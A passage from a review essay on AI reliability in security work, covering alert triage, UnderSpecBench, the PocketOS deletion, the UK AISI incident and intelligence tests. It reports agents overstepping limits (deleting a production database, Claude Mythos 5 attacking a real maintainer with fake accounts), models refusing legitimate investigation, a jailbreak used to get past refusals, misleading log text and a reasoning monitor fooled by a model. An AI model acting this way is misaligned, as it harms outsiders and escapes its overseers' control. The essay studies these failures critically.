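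The improvement must therefore come from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions say that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, that an empty search doesn't show an alert is harmless, and that, for a scan, the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. Its searches also came back empty less often when the alert came from an attack. At least one search found nothing in only 10 of its 225 investigations of these alerts, compared with 97 to 208 for the standard approaches. Across all alerts, including harmless ones, about a quarter of its searches found nothing. The study doesn't test which of these changes mattered most, which would be useful to know because better instructions are much cheaper than two extra agents.

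The advice about scans suits this benchmark unusually well. Two detection rules, both triggered by failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A program that escalated every alert from these two rules would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both measures. An agent given one alert at a time doesn't have this information, so the standard approaches' failures are still real. But the sample contains very few cases where an attack and a harmless event trigger the same rule, which is what makes triage difficult. Of the five attack alerts that didn't come from the web-server scans, AIDA caught one.

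The researchers also tried AIDA on recordings of a second network, where the attack included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly flagged two of 317 harmless ones. This is encouraging, but 20 attack alerts is a small sample, and there are no results for the standard approaches on this network.

AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the underlying model. On the set of 300 alerts, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B did about as well as GPT-4.1, while the older Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of attack alerts. The study tested the five standard approaches only with GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. A leading model from late 2026 would probably miss far fewer than 40% of these alerts, but the study didn't test one.

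### Losing an alert and losing an attack

One attack can set off many alerts, so the share of attack alerts a model misses can make it look more dangerous than it is. Almost all of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH came from two kinds of scan. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from one kind and 47 of the 94 from the other, so an analyst would have heard about both.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, counts attacks instead, and treats an attack as lost only if the model closes every alert about it. Canale simulated a company with 200 employees and over 400,000 logged events a day, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. Conventional detection software combines suspicious events into about 85 alerts a day and gives each a risk score between 0 and 1. A language model then receives up to 25 of the events behind an alert, with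 some facts about the people and devices involved. The model closes the alert if it is at least 70% confident that the alert is harmless.

In the main test, the detection software had found 39 of 73 attacks before the model saw anything:

| Who decides | False alarms per day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No model; analysts see every alert | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
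| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 |
| Flash-Lite, with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |

Without tools or limits, the two models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also missed 44% and 31% of the attacks. A company that measured only how much work the models saved its analysts would rate them highly despite the missed attacks.

Under the fixed limits in the last row, the model may close an alert only if it is at least 90% confident and the alert's risk score is below 0.9. This rule caught 6 of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had missed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

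Canale then built a complete system that applies fixed rules before the model. Rare, severe warnings and alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. The model handles only the rest, and it needs 90% confidence to close an alert. The system also uses better detection software, which links events that involve the same people, devices and programs.

Across three simulated companies, this software detected 127 of 209 attacks. Fixed rules sent 102 of those to analysts regardless of the model's judgment, so the other 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 missed none of these 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new simulated companies, it missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it. Canale therefore attributes the perfect result to the first three simulations rather than to the system. Over all six, the model missed about 8% of the attacks that depended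 on it, and under 2% of all the attacks the software had detected.

The fixed rules limited which alerts Gemini 4 could close, and without them it would have lost about four attacks in the first three simulations. The better detection software made a bigger difference. In one of these simulations, 37% of attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 worked with the simpler software and 67% with the better one, with the same number of false alarms. The better software raises several alerts about each attack, so the model can close one by mistake without hiding the attack. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

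A rule that relies on the model's confidence works only if that confidence reflects how likely the model is to be right. Canale also trained a small model for triage. It reported 90% confidence in every answer, as all its training examples had, so the confidence requirement never stopped it from closing an alert.

Training with rewards also made this model more inclined to close alerts. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point and closing an attack lost 1 point. Sending an alert for review earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it was harmless. If p is the chance of an attack, then on average

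closing earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

review earns 0.5p

Closing is the better choice whenever p is below 0.4. No security team would want to close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. On attack types absent from its training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before this stage and 43% to 86% after it, across six runs. Canale can't confirm that the reward was the cause, but the result fits the evidence that rewards train models to answer when they should hold back.

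Canale also found that attackers could get models to close more alerts by writing misleading text into the logs.

The simulation is easier for the system than a real company would be in some ways. Every event is logged and the records of who owns which device are complete, so Canale regards the positive results as best cases. The simulated company also suffers about 49 attacks a day, which is unrealistically many for 200 people. With fewer attacks, false alarms would make up a much larger share of what analysts read. The detection software is a weaker part of the system than the model. It raised no alert for 82 of the 209 attacks, so the model had no chance to catch them. The whole system caught only 14 of 81 attacks of types that the detection rules weren't tuned for.

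### Refusing legitimate work

Models can also fail defenders by refusing to help. To understand an attack, an analyst may need to ask a model to take apart the attacker's program and explain how it works. An attacker who wants to reuse the program might make the same request.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, according to *The safety penalty*, an article from Cisco's threat research group, Talos. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, reports that the models involved were Claude Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing the exploit almost like using it. Hugging Face finished the investigation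 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. Cisco Talos says the switch delayed the response.

Jajodia and colleagues had the same problem in SIABench. GPT-5 returned policy-violation errors on legitimate analysis, so they used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) to make it complete every scenario. An ordinary customer might get worse results from GPT-5 than the benchmark suggests.

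Neither example shows how common such refusals are. Cisco Talos gives no rate and advises security teams to measure their own. It also argues in its article that companies should control their own safeguards, for instance by automatically sending refused requests to a model they run themselves. Antipov mentions a separate study in which models refused legitimate defensive requests noticeably more often when the requests contained sensitive terms. This suggests that models react partly to a request's vocabulary instead of its purpose.

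But even a model that read every request carefully would have trouble, because requests often don't show the user's purpose. Asking the user wouldn't settle it, since an attacker can also claim to be investigating an incident. The model needs evidence of who the user is that doesn't rely on the user's word, such as a check the provider has already made on the customer.

### Attack, defence and choosing a model

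Cisco released a broader comparison, Sec-ACE, on 2 December 2026. Yang and Karbasi (2026), in *Sec-ACE*, describe 1,294 challenges and results for 28 models. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, gives the leading scores:

| Kind of work | Size | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles (finding a hidden piece of text) | 850 tasks | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
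| Breaking into live vulnerable systems | 229 tasks | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigating intrusions | 37 scenarios, 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repairing vulnerable software | 178 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

These scores don't show that models are better at attack than defence, because breaking into a system and answering a question about an intrusion aren't equally difficult. The tasks are also graded differently. A program can check whether a break-in succeeded, as on the cyber range that GPT-6 Astra solved, whereas another language model judges whether a repair has fixed the fault.

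The investigation scores suggest that some evidence is much harder to interpret than the average implies. On questions about hunting for intruders in Windows logs, the best score was only 64.3%.

Yang and Karbasi report that no model leads in every kind of work. This is partly because many models didn't compete in every kind. Ten models have no results for attack tasks, in eight cases because their providers refuse such tasks or don't serve them. These ten hold seven of the eight best defence scores. This may be simply because some of the companies with the strongest models also restrict them the most, so it doesn't show that refusing to attack makes a model better at defence. Refusals may also have lowered the scores of models that did take part in the attack tasks, since 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026) notes that they sometimes refused to act against live systems.

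Sec-ACE also provides little evidence about triage. Its investigation questions have definite answers, and a model that can reconstruct what an intruder did might still be poor at recognising false alarms.

A good average score also doesn't always mean a model is reliable. In *Choose your fighter*, Bianco (2026) describes how Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each combination examined the same 80,054 log records in five rounds and judged whether they were real or computer-generated. More reasoning effort often raised the cost without improving the result, and sometimes lowered the score. Some combinations with good typical scores occasionally had a bad round, which matters in triage because one bad judgment can close the only alert about an attack.

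However, all the records were synthetic, so a model that was suspicious of everything would have scored well without reading them carefully. The test therefore can't distinguish good judgment from blanket suspicion. Adding real logs would fix this.

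## Can agents tell what they are allowed to touch?

Whether an agent is allowed to touch something depends on what the engineer meant, who owns the object and who else relies on it, and a short request seldom covers all of that. An agent that deletes the wrong branch may leave no way to recover it, whereas a real alert closed by mistake stays in the records.

UnderSpecBench, the set of 2,208 software instructions that Ji and colleagues released in July 2026, measures how often coding agents get this wrong. Each of its 69 task families draws on a documented accident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. The tasks that destroy data, for instance, draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its own production database in 2017. Within a family, only the wording changes, in three ways:

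- how clearly it states the action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the object to act on (four levels)
- how far the consequences reach (two levels, either a contained development copy or a shared system where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it)

After each run, a program compares the system's state with its state before the run. The run is a *safe success* if the agent did the intended thing to the intended object and nothing more. A run can have a *wrong target* (the agent acted on some other object), *excessive scope* (the agent did more than the task required), or both.

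### "Delete the old one"

Suppose a project has three branches that nobody has changed for months. The engineer wants to delete temp-42, a colleague still needs temp-17, and the third is a protected release branch. The clearest wording names temp-42. The vaguest is "delete the old one", which fits all three. The program would score the agent's possible responses like this:

| What the agent does | Score |
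|---|---|
| Deletes only temp-42 | Safe success, even if it guessed |
| Deletes temp-17 | Wrong target, and excessive scope because it belongs to someone else |
| Deletes temp-42 with a needlessly destructive command | Excessive scope |
| Deletes all three | Wrong target and excessive scope |
| Asks which one | No action; recorded as a question |

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness. The following figures cover only the runs in which the agent acted, and each row averages over all levels of the other two features:

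| Wording | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Object described most vaguely | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action stated most clearly | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action stated most vaguely | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained consequences | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Far-reaching consequences | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Ambiguity about the object of a request does the most harm, because the agent can't resolve it from anything else. If the engineer names temp-42 but is vague about what to do with it, the agent can narrow down the action, since people do only a few things to temporary branches. But if she asks for a deletion without naming the branch, the agent can't tell from the files which one she meant. In the logs, agents pick a plausible object from the surrounding files and act on it without checking.

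The 8.6% is surprisingly low even for guessing. An agent that picked at random would be right a third of the time with three candidates, and 8.6% of the time with about a dozen. The surrounding files may have pointed to the wrong object, or agents may have acted on several candidates at once. We can't tell these explanations apart from the published rates, because 84% to 95% of the runs with a wrong target were also counted as having excessive scope, so the two categories mostly record the same mistake.

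Missing information doesn't explain every boundary violation. Even when the instruction named the object exactly, 32% of the agents' actions crossed a boundary, usually because the agent did too much to the right object. However, some of those instructions were vague about the action, and the paper gives no separate score for instructions that were fully clear.

### How often do agents cross the line?

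The paper's abstract says that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. These are percentages of the runs in which the agent did something. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%:

| Model and harness | Acted | Crossed a boundary, share of all runs | Crossed a boundary, share of runs that acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
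| Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenCode | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, OpenCode | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, Codex | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek V4, OpenCode | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

The share of all runs in which an agent did damage helps in deciding whether to give it access to a server. Once the agent has changed something, the more relevant figure is the share of damaging runs among those in which it acted, and that figure is a reason to check the change.

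DeepSeek V4 had the highest rate of safe successes, at 36.8% of all runs, but also the most boundary violations. Its actions were no worse than the other models', but it acted far more often and almost never asked. A test that counted only correctly completed tasks would have ranked it first.

Ji and colleagues advise choosing a harness that gives the agent a tool for asking questions, because Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its developer's Codex harness as in OpenCode. But it crossed boundaries just as often in both. In the Codex harness it also did the right thing less often (15.5% of runs, against 25.3% in OpenCode) and stopped at a plan or dry run less often. The extra questions seem to have replaced harmless behaviour, and they aren't much use unless they replace bad guesses.

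### Higher stakes, same behaviour

The agents acted almost as often when the consequences were far-reaching (64.0% of runs) as when they were contained (65.5%), although a cautious assistant would hesitate more before changing a system that other people depend on. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. The largest drop in any of the five combinations was 5 percentage points, and in one combination the agent acted slightly more often when the consequences were far-reaching.

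Ji and colleagues suggest that agents react to missing information in an instruction rather than to the danger of carrying it out. If "the old one" could mean any of three branches, the agent can list them and ask. But when an instruction is complete and the system is live, there is no missing fact to ask for. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that agents asked more often as the description of the object became vaguer. It would also explain why agents in *AM-Bench* so rarely asked about rules that the request had left out.

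The evidence that agents are indifferent to the stakes is weaker than it looks, though. Only the wording changed with the stakes, so an agent that looked around would have found the same files either way. The vaguer statements of intent also came with hints that the system was live, and agents acted less often on those (58.5%, against 72.3% for the clearest). The results for intent may therefore partly reflect caution about the stakes.

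How often agents exceed their scope depends much more on what the task lets them change than on what they are told about it. On tasks with a self-contained object, such as one build file, agents exceeded the scope in 14% to 38% of runs. They did so in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic control, and in 77% on infrastructure and monitoring. For example, an agent asked to silence one alert might edit an alerting rule that covers several services, which would also silence alerts that other people need. The 77% figure is rough, partly because the paper lists seven task families for this category in one place and three in another.

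### Is this a fair test?

The researchers switched off the confirmation prompts that these products normally offer. As in *AM-Bench*, nobody was there to answer questions, so asking a sensible one didn't count toward the safe-success rate. The agents still didn't have to guess, because they could have stopped.

Some of the systems were also imitations. The agents used real git, the standard program for managing branches, but mock versions of heavier services such as Kubernetes, which companies use to run software across many machines. Tasks that involved controlling live services had the worst results, and they probably relied most on the imitations. An agent that noticed the imitation might reasonably have cared less about what it broke. The study doesn't report whether any did.

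The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models from 2025, and none of the three models tested is close to the best models of late 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reliably pointed out when a question about mutual funds left a choice open, so they might also ask which branch to delete. But operating a server is different enough from answering a question about a fund that this needs to be tested.

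Ji and colleagues describe the results as a stress test of agents working alone. The results don't predict how often accidents happen in products where a person approves each action.

### Asking permission first

Many coding products show the user a command and wait for approval before running it. This should help when the target is ambiguous, because the approval prompt names the branch the agent chose. An engineer who reads "delete temp-17" can see the mistake even though her own request caused it. Approval helps less when the agent does more than it was asked to, since an edit to a shared configuration file may look ordinary.

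The protection depends on people reading the prompts. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of them. Anthropic says people who see too many prompts stop considering each one, which it calls *approval fatigue*. It cites this as a reason for "auto mode", which lets the agent continue without asking about every step.

People can approve 93% of an agent's requests and still be paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 would do damage. A careful user might refuse all 10, along with 60 others she didn't like. A user who refused 70 at random would stop fewer than one of the harmful requests on average. Both users approve 93% of requests. The share of harmful requests that people approve matters more, and it can't be worked out from the overall rate.

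Still, a person who approves nearly everything may be doing so out of habit. It would make sense to save prompts for actions that could do serious damage. The agent shouldn't decide which actions those are, given how little the stakes affected its behaviour in UnderSpecBench. Ji and colleagues suggest letting agents work freely on self-contained objects while requiring a person's approval for changes to deployment, traffic or capacity. They also suggest having the operating system block or hold dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, so that the protection doesn't rely on the agent cooperating.

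### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of accidents involving AI, records that the coding agent Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups while working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes. The deletion, made through the hosting company Railway, disrupted the rental businesses until Railway helped recover the data. Railway also improved its safeguards.

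The loss and recovery of PocketOS's data seem fairly certain, because the company could see for itself that the data had gone. The explanation for the loss is less certain. It comes mainly from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and partly from the agent. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* summarises his account, in which the agent found that its credentials didn't match and dealt with this by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, which PocketOS hadn't realised could delete volumes. In a press report that the AI Incident Database archives, Crane writes that the agent did this "entirely on its own initiative".

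The Verge warns readers to be sceptical of details that come from the chatbot. That applies especially to the "confession", in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A model asked to explain its action writes something that plausibly fits the conversation but may have little to do with what caused the action. The confession is decent evidence that somebody had given the agent some rules, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored them.

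Ji and colleagues cite the incident as a case of underspecification, because the instruction didn't enforce the limit to staging. On Crane's account, that explains only part of what happened. The task was in staging, and the agent left staging when it hit an obstacle. It may have treated having a working token as permission to use it. A clearer instruction might have stopped that, but a token that couldn't delete live data would have prevented the loss however the agent read the instruction.

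### A real person or part of the exercise?

In a security test, an agent has permission to attack, but only inside the exercise, so it has to tell which systems are part of the exercise and which belong to people outside it.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing whether models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and Claude Mythos 5's cyber safeguards off. On 28 July, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating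 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute also accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour.

The model may have misread its context, since it referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in July for three earlier incidents, in which its models had been told they had no internet access but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. After a closer look, it withdrew that explanation in September and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated.

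### The replay

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the obvious explanation by replaying the incident from just before the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers could change what the model knew by editing the summary. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator with no internet connection supplied the results of the model's actions. The researchers ran the replay 25 times for each number of clarifications, and separately asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

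With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and harmful. But even with all 16, it continued with the attack or preparations for it in all 25 runs.

The attacks didn't become rarer as the model's answers improved, so correcting its understanding of the situation wasn't enough to stop them. If it had attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, better answers should have come with fewer attacks.

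An explicit instruction worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly present those three runs as a concern. The other 22 suggest that Mythos 5 responded far more to a direct ban than to facts that should have led it to the same conclusion. But a company can't write a ban for every stranger its agent might come across.

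One objection is that asking a model about harm draws its attention to harm, so its answer may not show what it was considering while it worked. The results do depend on the wording of the question. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) still clearly attacked in situations where they answered correctly, but this gap between answer and action mostly disappeared in the other models. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that suspected this was correct.

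In its study of the earlier incidents, Anthropic avoided part of this problem by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results that the model had seen during one incident, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to take those results as signs of a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence better when it wasn't in the middle of a task that depended on the answer.

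Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning the model favours conclusions that let it finish the job. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than the other models they compared, including less capable ones, and all of the bad arguments supported the view that he was simulated. One was that the exercise must have a solution, so the only route the model had found must be part of it. This one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments for a true conclusion are easier to overlook.

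Another of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7, did behave more as if it lacked information. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. Nothing in the instructions specified which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A clear list of permitted systems would probably have helped it a good deal.

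### Have newer models improved?

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios in which the model had permission to attack one target and might be tempted to go after an outsider. They measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and examined the reasons it gave when it didn't:

| Model | Tried to deliver the attack | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
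| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it didn't expect the attack to work. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might behave differently on a real network.

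The newer Anthropic models clearly did better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, because adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. The institute says it can't rule out awareness, and no published evidence rules it out either.

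The size of the improvement also depends on the scenario. In Anthropic's own simulation of the earlier incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The fall was much larger in the institute's scenarios, from 60% to 1% or less. Anthropic says the two newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated.

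Biased reasoning also makes agents harder to supervise. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the earlier Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions while the model is working reliably caught the same behaviour.

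## How reliable are models in intelligence and military analysis?

Intelligence analysts work from fragments, some of which an opponent has hidden or faked, and they may never learn whether they were right. Within this work, models are best at identifying people and places from scattered evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests by the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI. In an intelligence agency, a *targeter* works out which people, accounts or buildings matter and where they are. This used to take scarce experts a lot of time, and Anthropic argues that this protected many people whose traces were already public. High scores on these tests are therefore also worrying, because they suggest that models could weaken that protection.

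### Accounts, photographs and posts

The first test has 200 tasks. A model reads simulated social media posts from two invented protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, and decides which accounts belong to the same person. The score combines *precision* (P), the share of the model's proposed links that are right, with *recall* (R), the share of the true links that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

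Claude Mythos Preview came closest to the highest score the evidence allowed, which was less than perfect because some accounts had too little in common to link with confidence. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the posts contained more noise and the people were more careful. A typical task had about 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

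F1 gives false links and missed links equal weight. A model with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72, and so does one with those figures reversed. But a false link can put a stranger under suspicion, while a missed link only leaves a file incomplete. A model wrote all the posts, and Anthropic admits that they contain repetitive, artificial phrasing. It treats the results as a comparison between models rather than a measure of how they would do with real people's accounts, which seems right.

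The second test uses real photographs from the sharing site Flickr. Models had to say where each one was taken, without searching the web or seeing the location data. The human figures come from an earlier study of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from street-level images:

| | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
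| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr champions (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | n/a |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | n/a |

Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating photographs. The Mythos models' lead over people is large, but people and models saw different images. The players could look and move around the scene, which should have helped them, while some of the models' Flickr photographs may have been easier to place. The researchers also removed photographs that were impossible to locate, so the models never needed to abstain. Even Mythos Preview missed by more than a kilometre on three quarters of the photographs, so its answers are often accurate enough to identify the region but not the street.

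One photograph shows a pub called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 weighed the name against other clues in the picture and correctly chose Cape Town. A more famous Stags Head in New Zealand misled Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 chose Wellington, and Opus 5, after some confused reasoning, chose Melbourne, Australia. Both answers were more than 10,000 kilometres off.

The name on the pub is ambiguous, so a model has to use the rest of the picture to identify the pub. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 made much the same mistake as the models that gave the famous answer to an altered riddle. Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' advantage to better vision and knowledge of the world. Both would help here, because a model without knowledge of the Cape Town pub has little basis for rejecting the famous one. One example doesn't show how often models make this mistake. The test also scores only one location per photograph,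 while an analyst would get more use from an answer that named both pubs and gave a probability for each.

A third test asked models to find where 1,697 anonymous Twitter users lived from a week of their posts, this time with a search tool. The posts date from 2010, and the researchers checked that models hadn't memorised them. The median error was about 20 km for Mythos Preview and 31 km for Sonnet 5, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. For 135 users, or 8%, at least one of the six models reliably guessed within a kilometre of home. Most had mentioned something specific, such as a street or a hall of residence. But Anthropic judges that 23 of the 135 were mostly lucky guesses, where the model knew the city and picked its centre, and the user happened to live nearby. Someone who saw only the 135 correct answers couldn't tell which ones the evidence supported.

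Models may have more trouble with false evidence than with missing evidence. The same researchers had models write navigation software for a simulated drone whose satellite signal might fail or be falsified. When the signal cut out, Opus 5's software got within five metres of the destination on about a third of flights. When a false signal drifted slowly away from the drone's true position, every model's software did poorly. This was an engineering test in a simple simulation, so it provides little direct evidence about analysts' work. But it resembles the finding in *AM-Bench* that agents notice a missing goal more easily than an ambiguous one. It may also be relevant to intelligence work because opponents who plant evidence try to make it look plausible.

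### Forecasting a war as it happened

Some intelligence questions, such as where someone lives, have a definite answer. Analysts also have to judge what a government will do next, often before the government has decided. The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best human forecasters on average across a wide mix of questions, but that average can hide weaker forecasting during a crisis.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested five models on the Middle East war that began at the end of February 2026. The models' training had ended before the war started, so they couldn't have learned the outcome. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and, for each one, gave the models news reports published before it, without summarising them or removing contradictions. The models then answered 42 questions about what would happen and gave a probability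 for each.

The models were best at tracing economic effects. After attacks led Qatar to halt production of liquefied natural gas, GPT-5.4 predicted that Europe and Asia would bid against each other for the remaining supply and that poorer Asian countries would run short first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that insurers could in effect close the Strait of Hormuz by refusing to cover ships, even if Iran didn't physically block it. Several models also reasoned sensibly about formal rules. When missiles flew towards British bases in Cyprus, these models noted that individual NATO members could get involved without the alliance going to war.

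The models had more trouble with political signals. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, mediators were reporting progress in talks in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave weight to these reports and suggested that the American military build-up was mainly meant to get a better deal. Sonnet 4.6 argued that the build-up had become too large for the United States to reverse without losing credibility. Sonnet 4.6 turned out to be right, but the talks were real evidence, and a sensible analyst could have given them some weight at the time.

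In another case, Gemini 3.1 Flash rated Britain's direct entry into the war as moderately to highly likely, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to Britain having stayed out of the first strikes and withdrawn its warships from the Gulf. A government's military actions are usually better evidence of its intentions than its opponents' public statements.

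The models' answers also weren't always consistent. On 27 February they mostly described open conflict as close, but when asked separately how the dispute would end, all of the models predicted a fairly quick diplomatic settlement. An analyst who asked only one of these questions could have got a very different picture from one who asked only the other.

Li and colleagues summarise the probabilities with a simple score:

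score = 1 − average of |p − o|

As in the Brier score, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The researchers checked the outcomes at least a week later.

| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak and early spread | 13 | 0.74 |
| Wider involvement and escalation | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

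Li and colleagues conclude that models handle economic chains of cause and effect better than ambiguous political intentions. The examples support this, but the scores are weaker evidence than they appear because the scoring method, unlike the Brier score, rewards exaggerated confidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.70. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, 0.63, which may partly reflect caution. The researchers acknowledge that confident answers can inflate the score.

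The scores for different subjects are also hard to compare. As with the Brier score, even a perfect forecaster does worse on events whose chance is closer to 50%, averaging 0.82 when the chance is 90% but 0.58 when it is 70%. Political events may have been less predictable. The study has no human forecasts on the same questions, which would show whether people also found the political ones harder.

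Some of the questions were ambiguous. One was, "Could nuclear weapons be used as part of the conflict?" Almost anybody would agree that they could, but the researchers scored the answer by whether they were used.

The models may also have seen news from after the cut-off date. A response from Sonnet 4.6 that the study dates to 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on 3 March. The model might have been repeating speculation, or news sites might have updated some articles after publishing them, so that a page with an early date contained later news. Access to later news wouldn't explain why the models did worse on politics, since it should have helped them, but the possibility makes the overall scores less trustworthy.

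### Why do models escalate in simulated crises?

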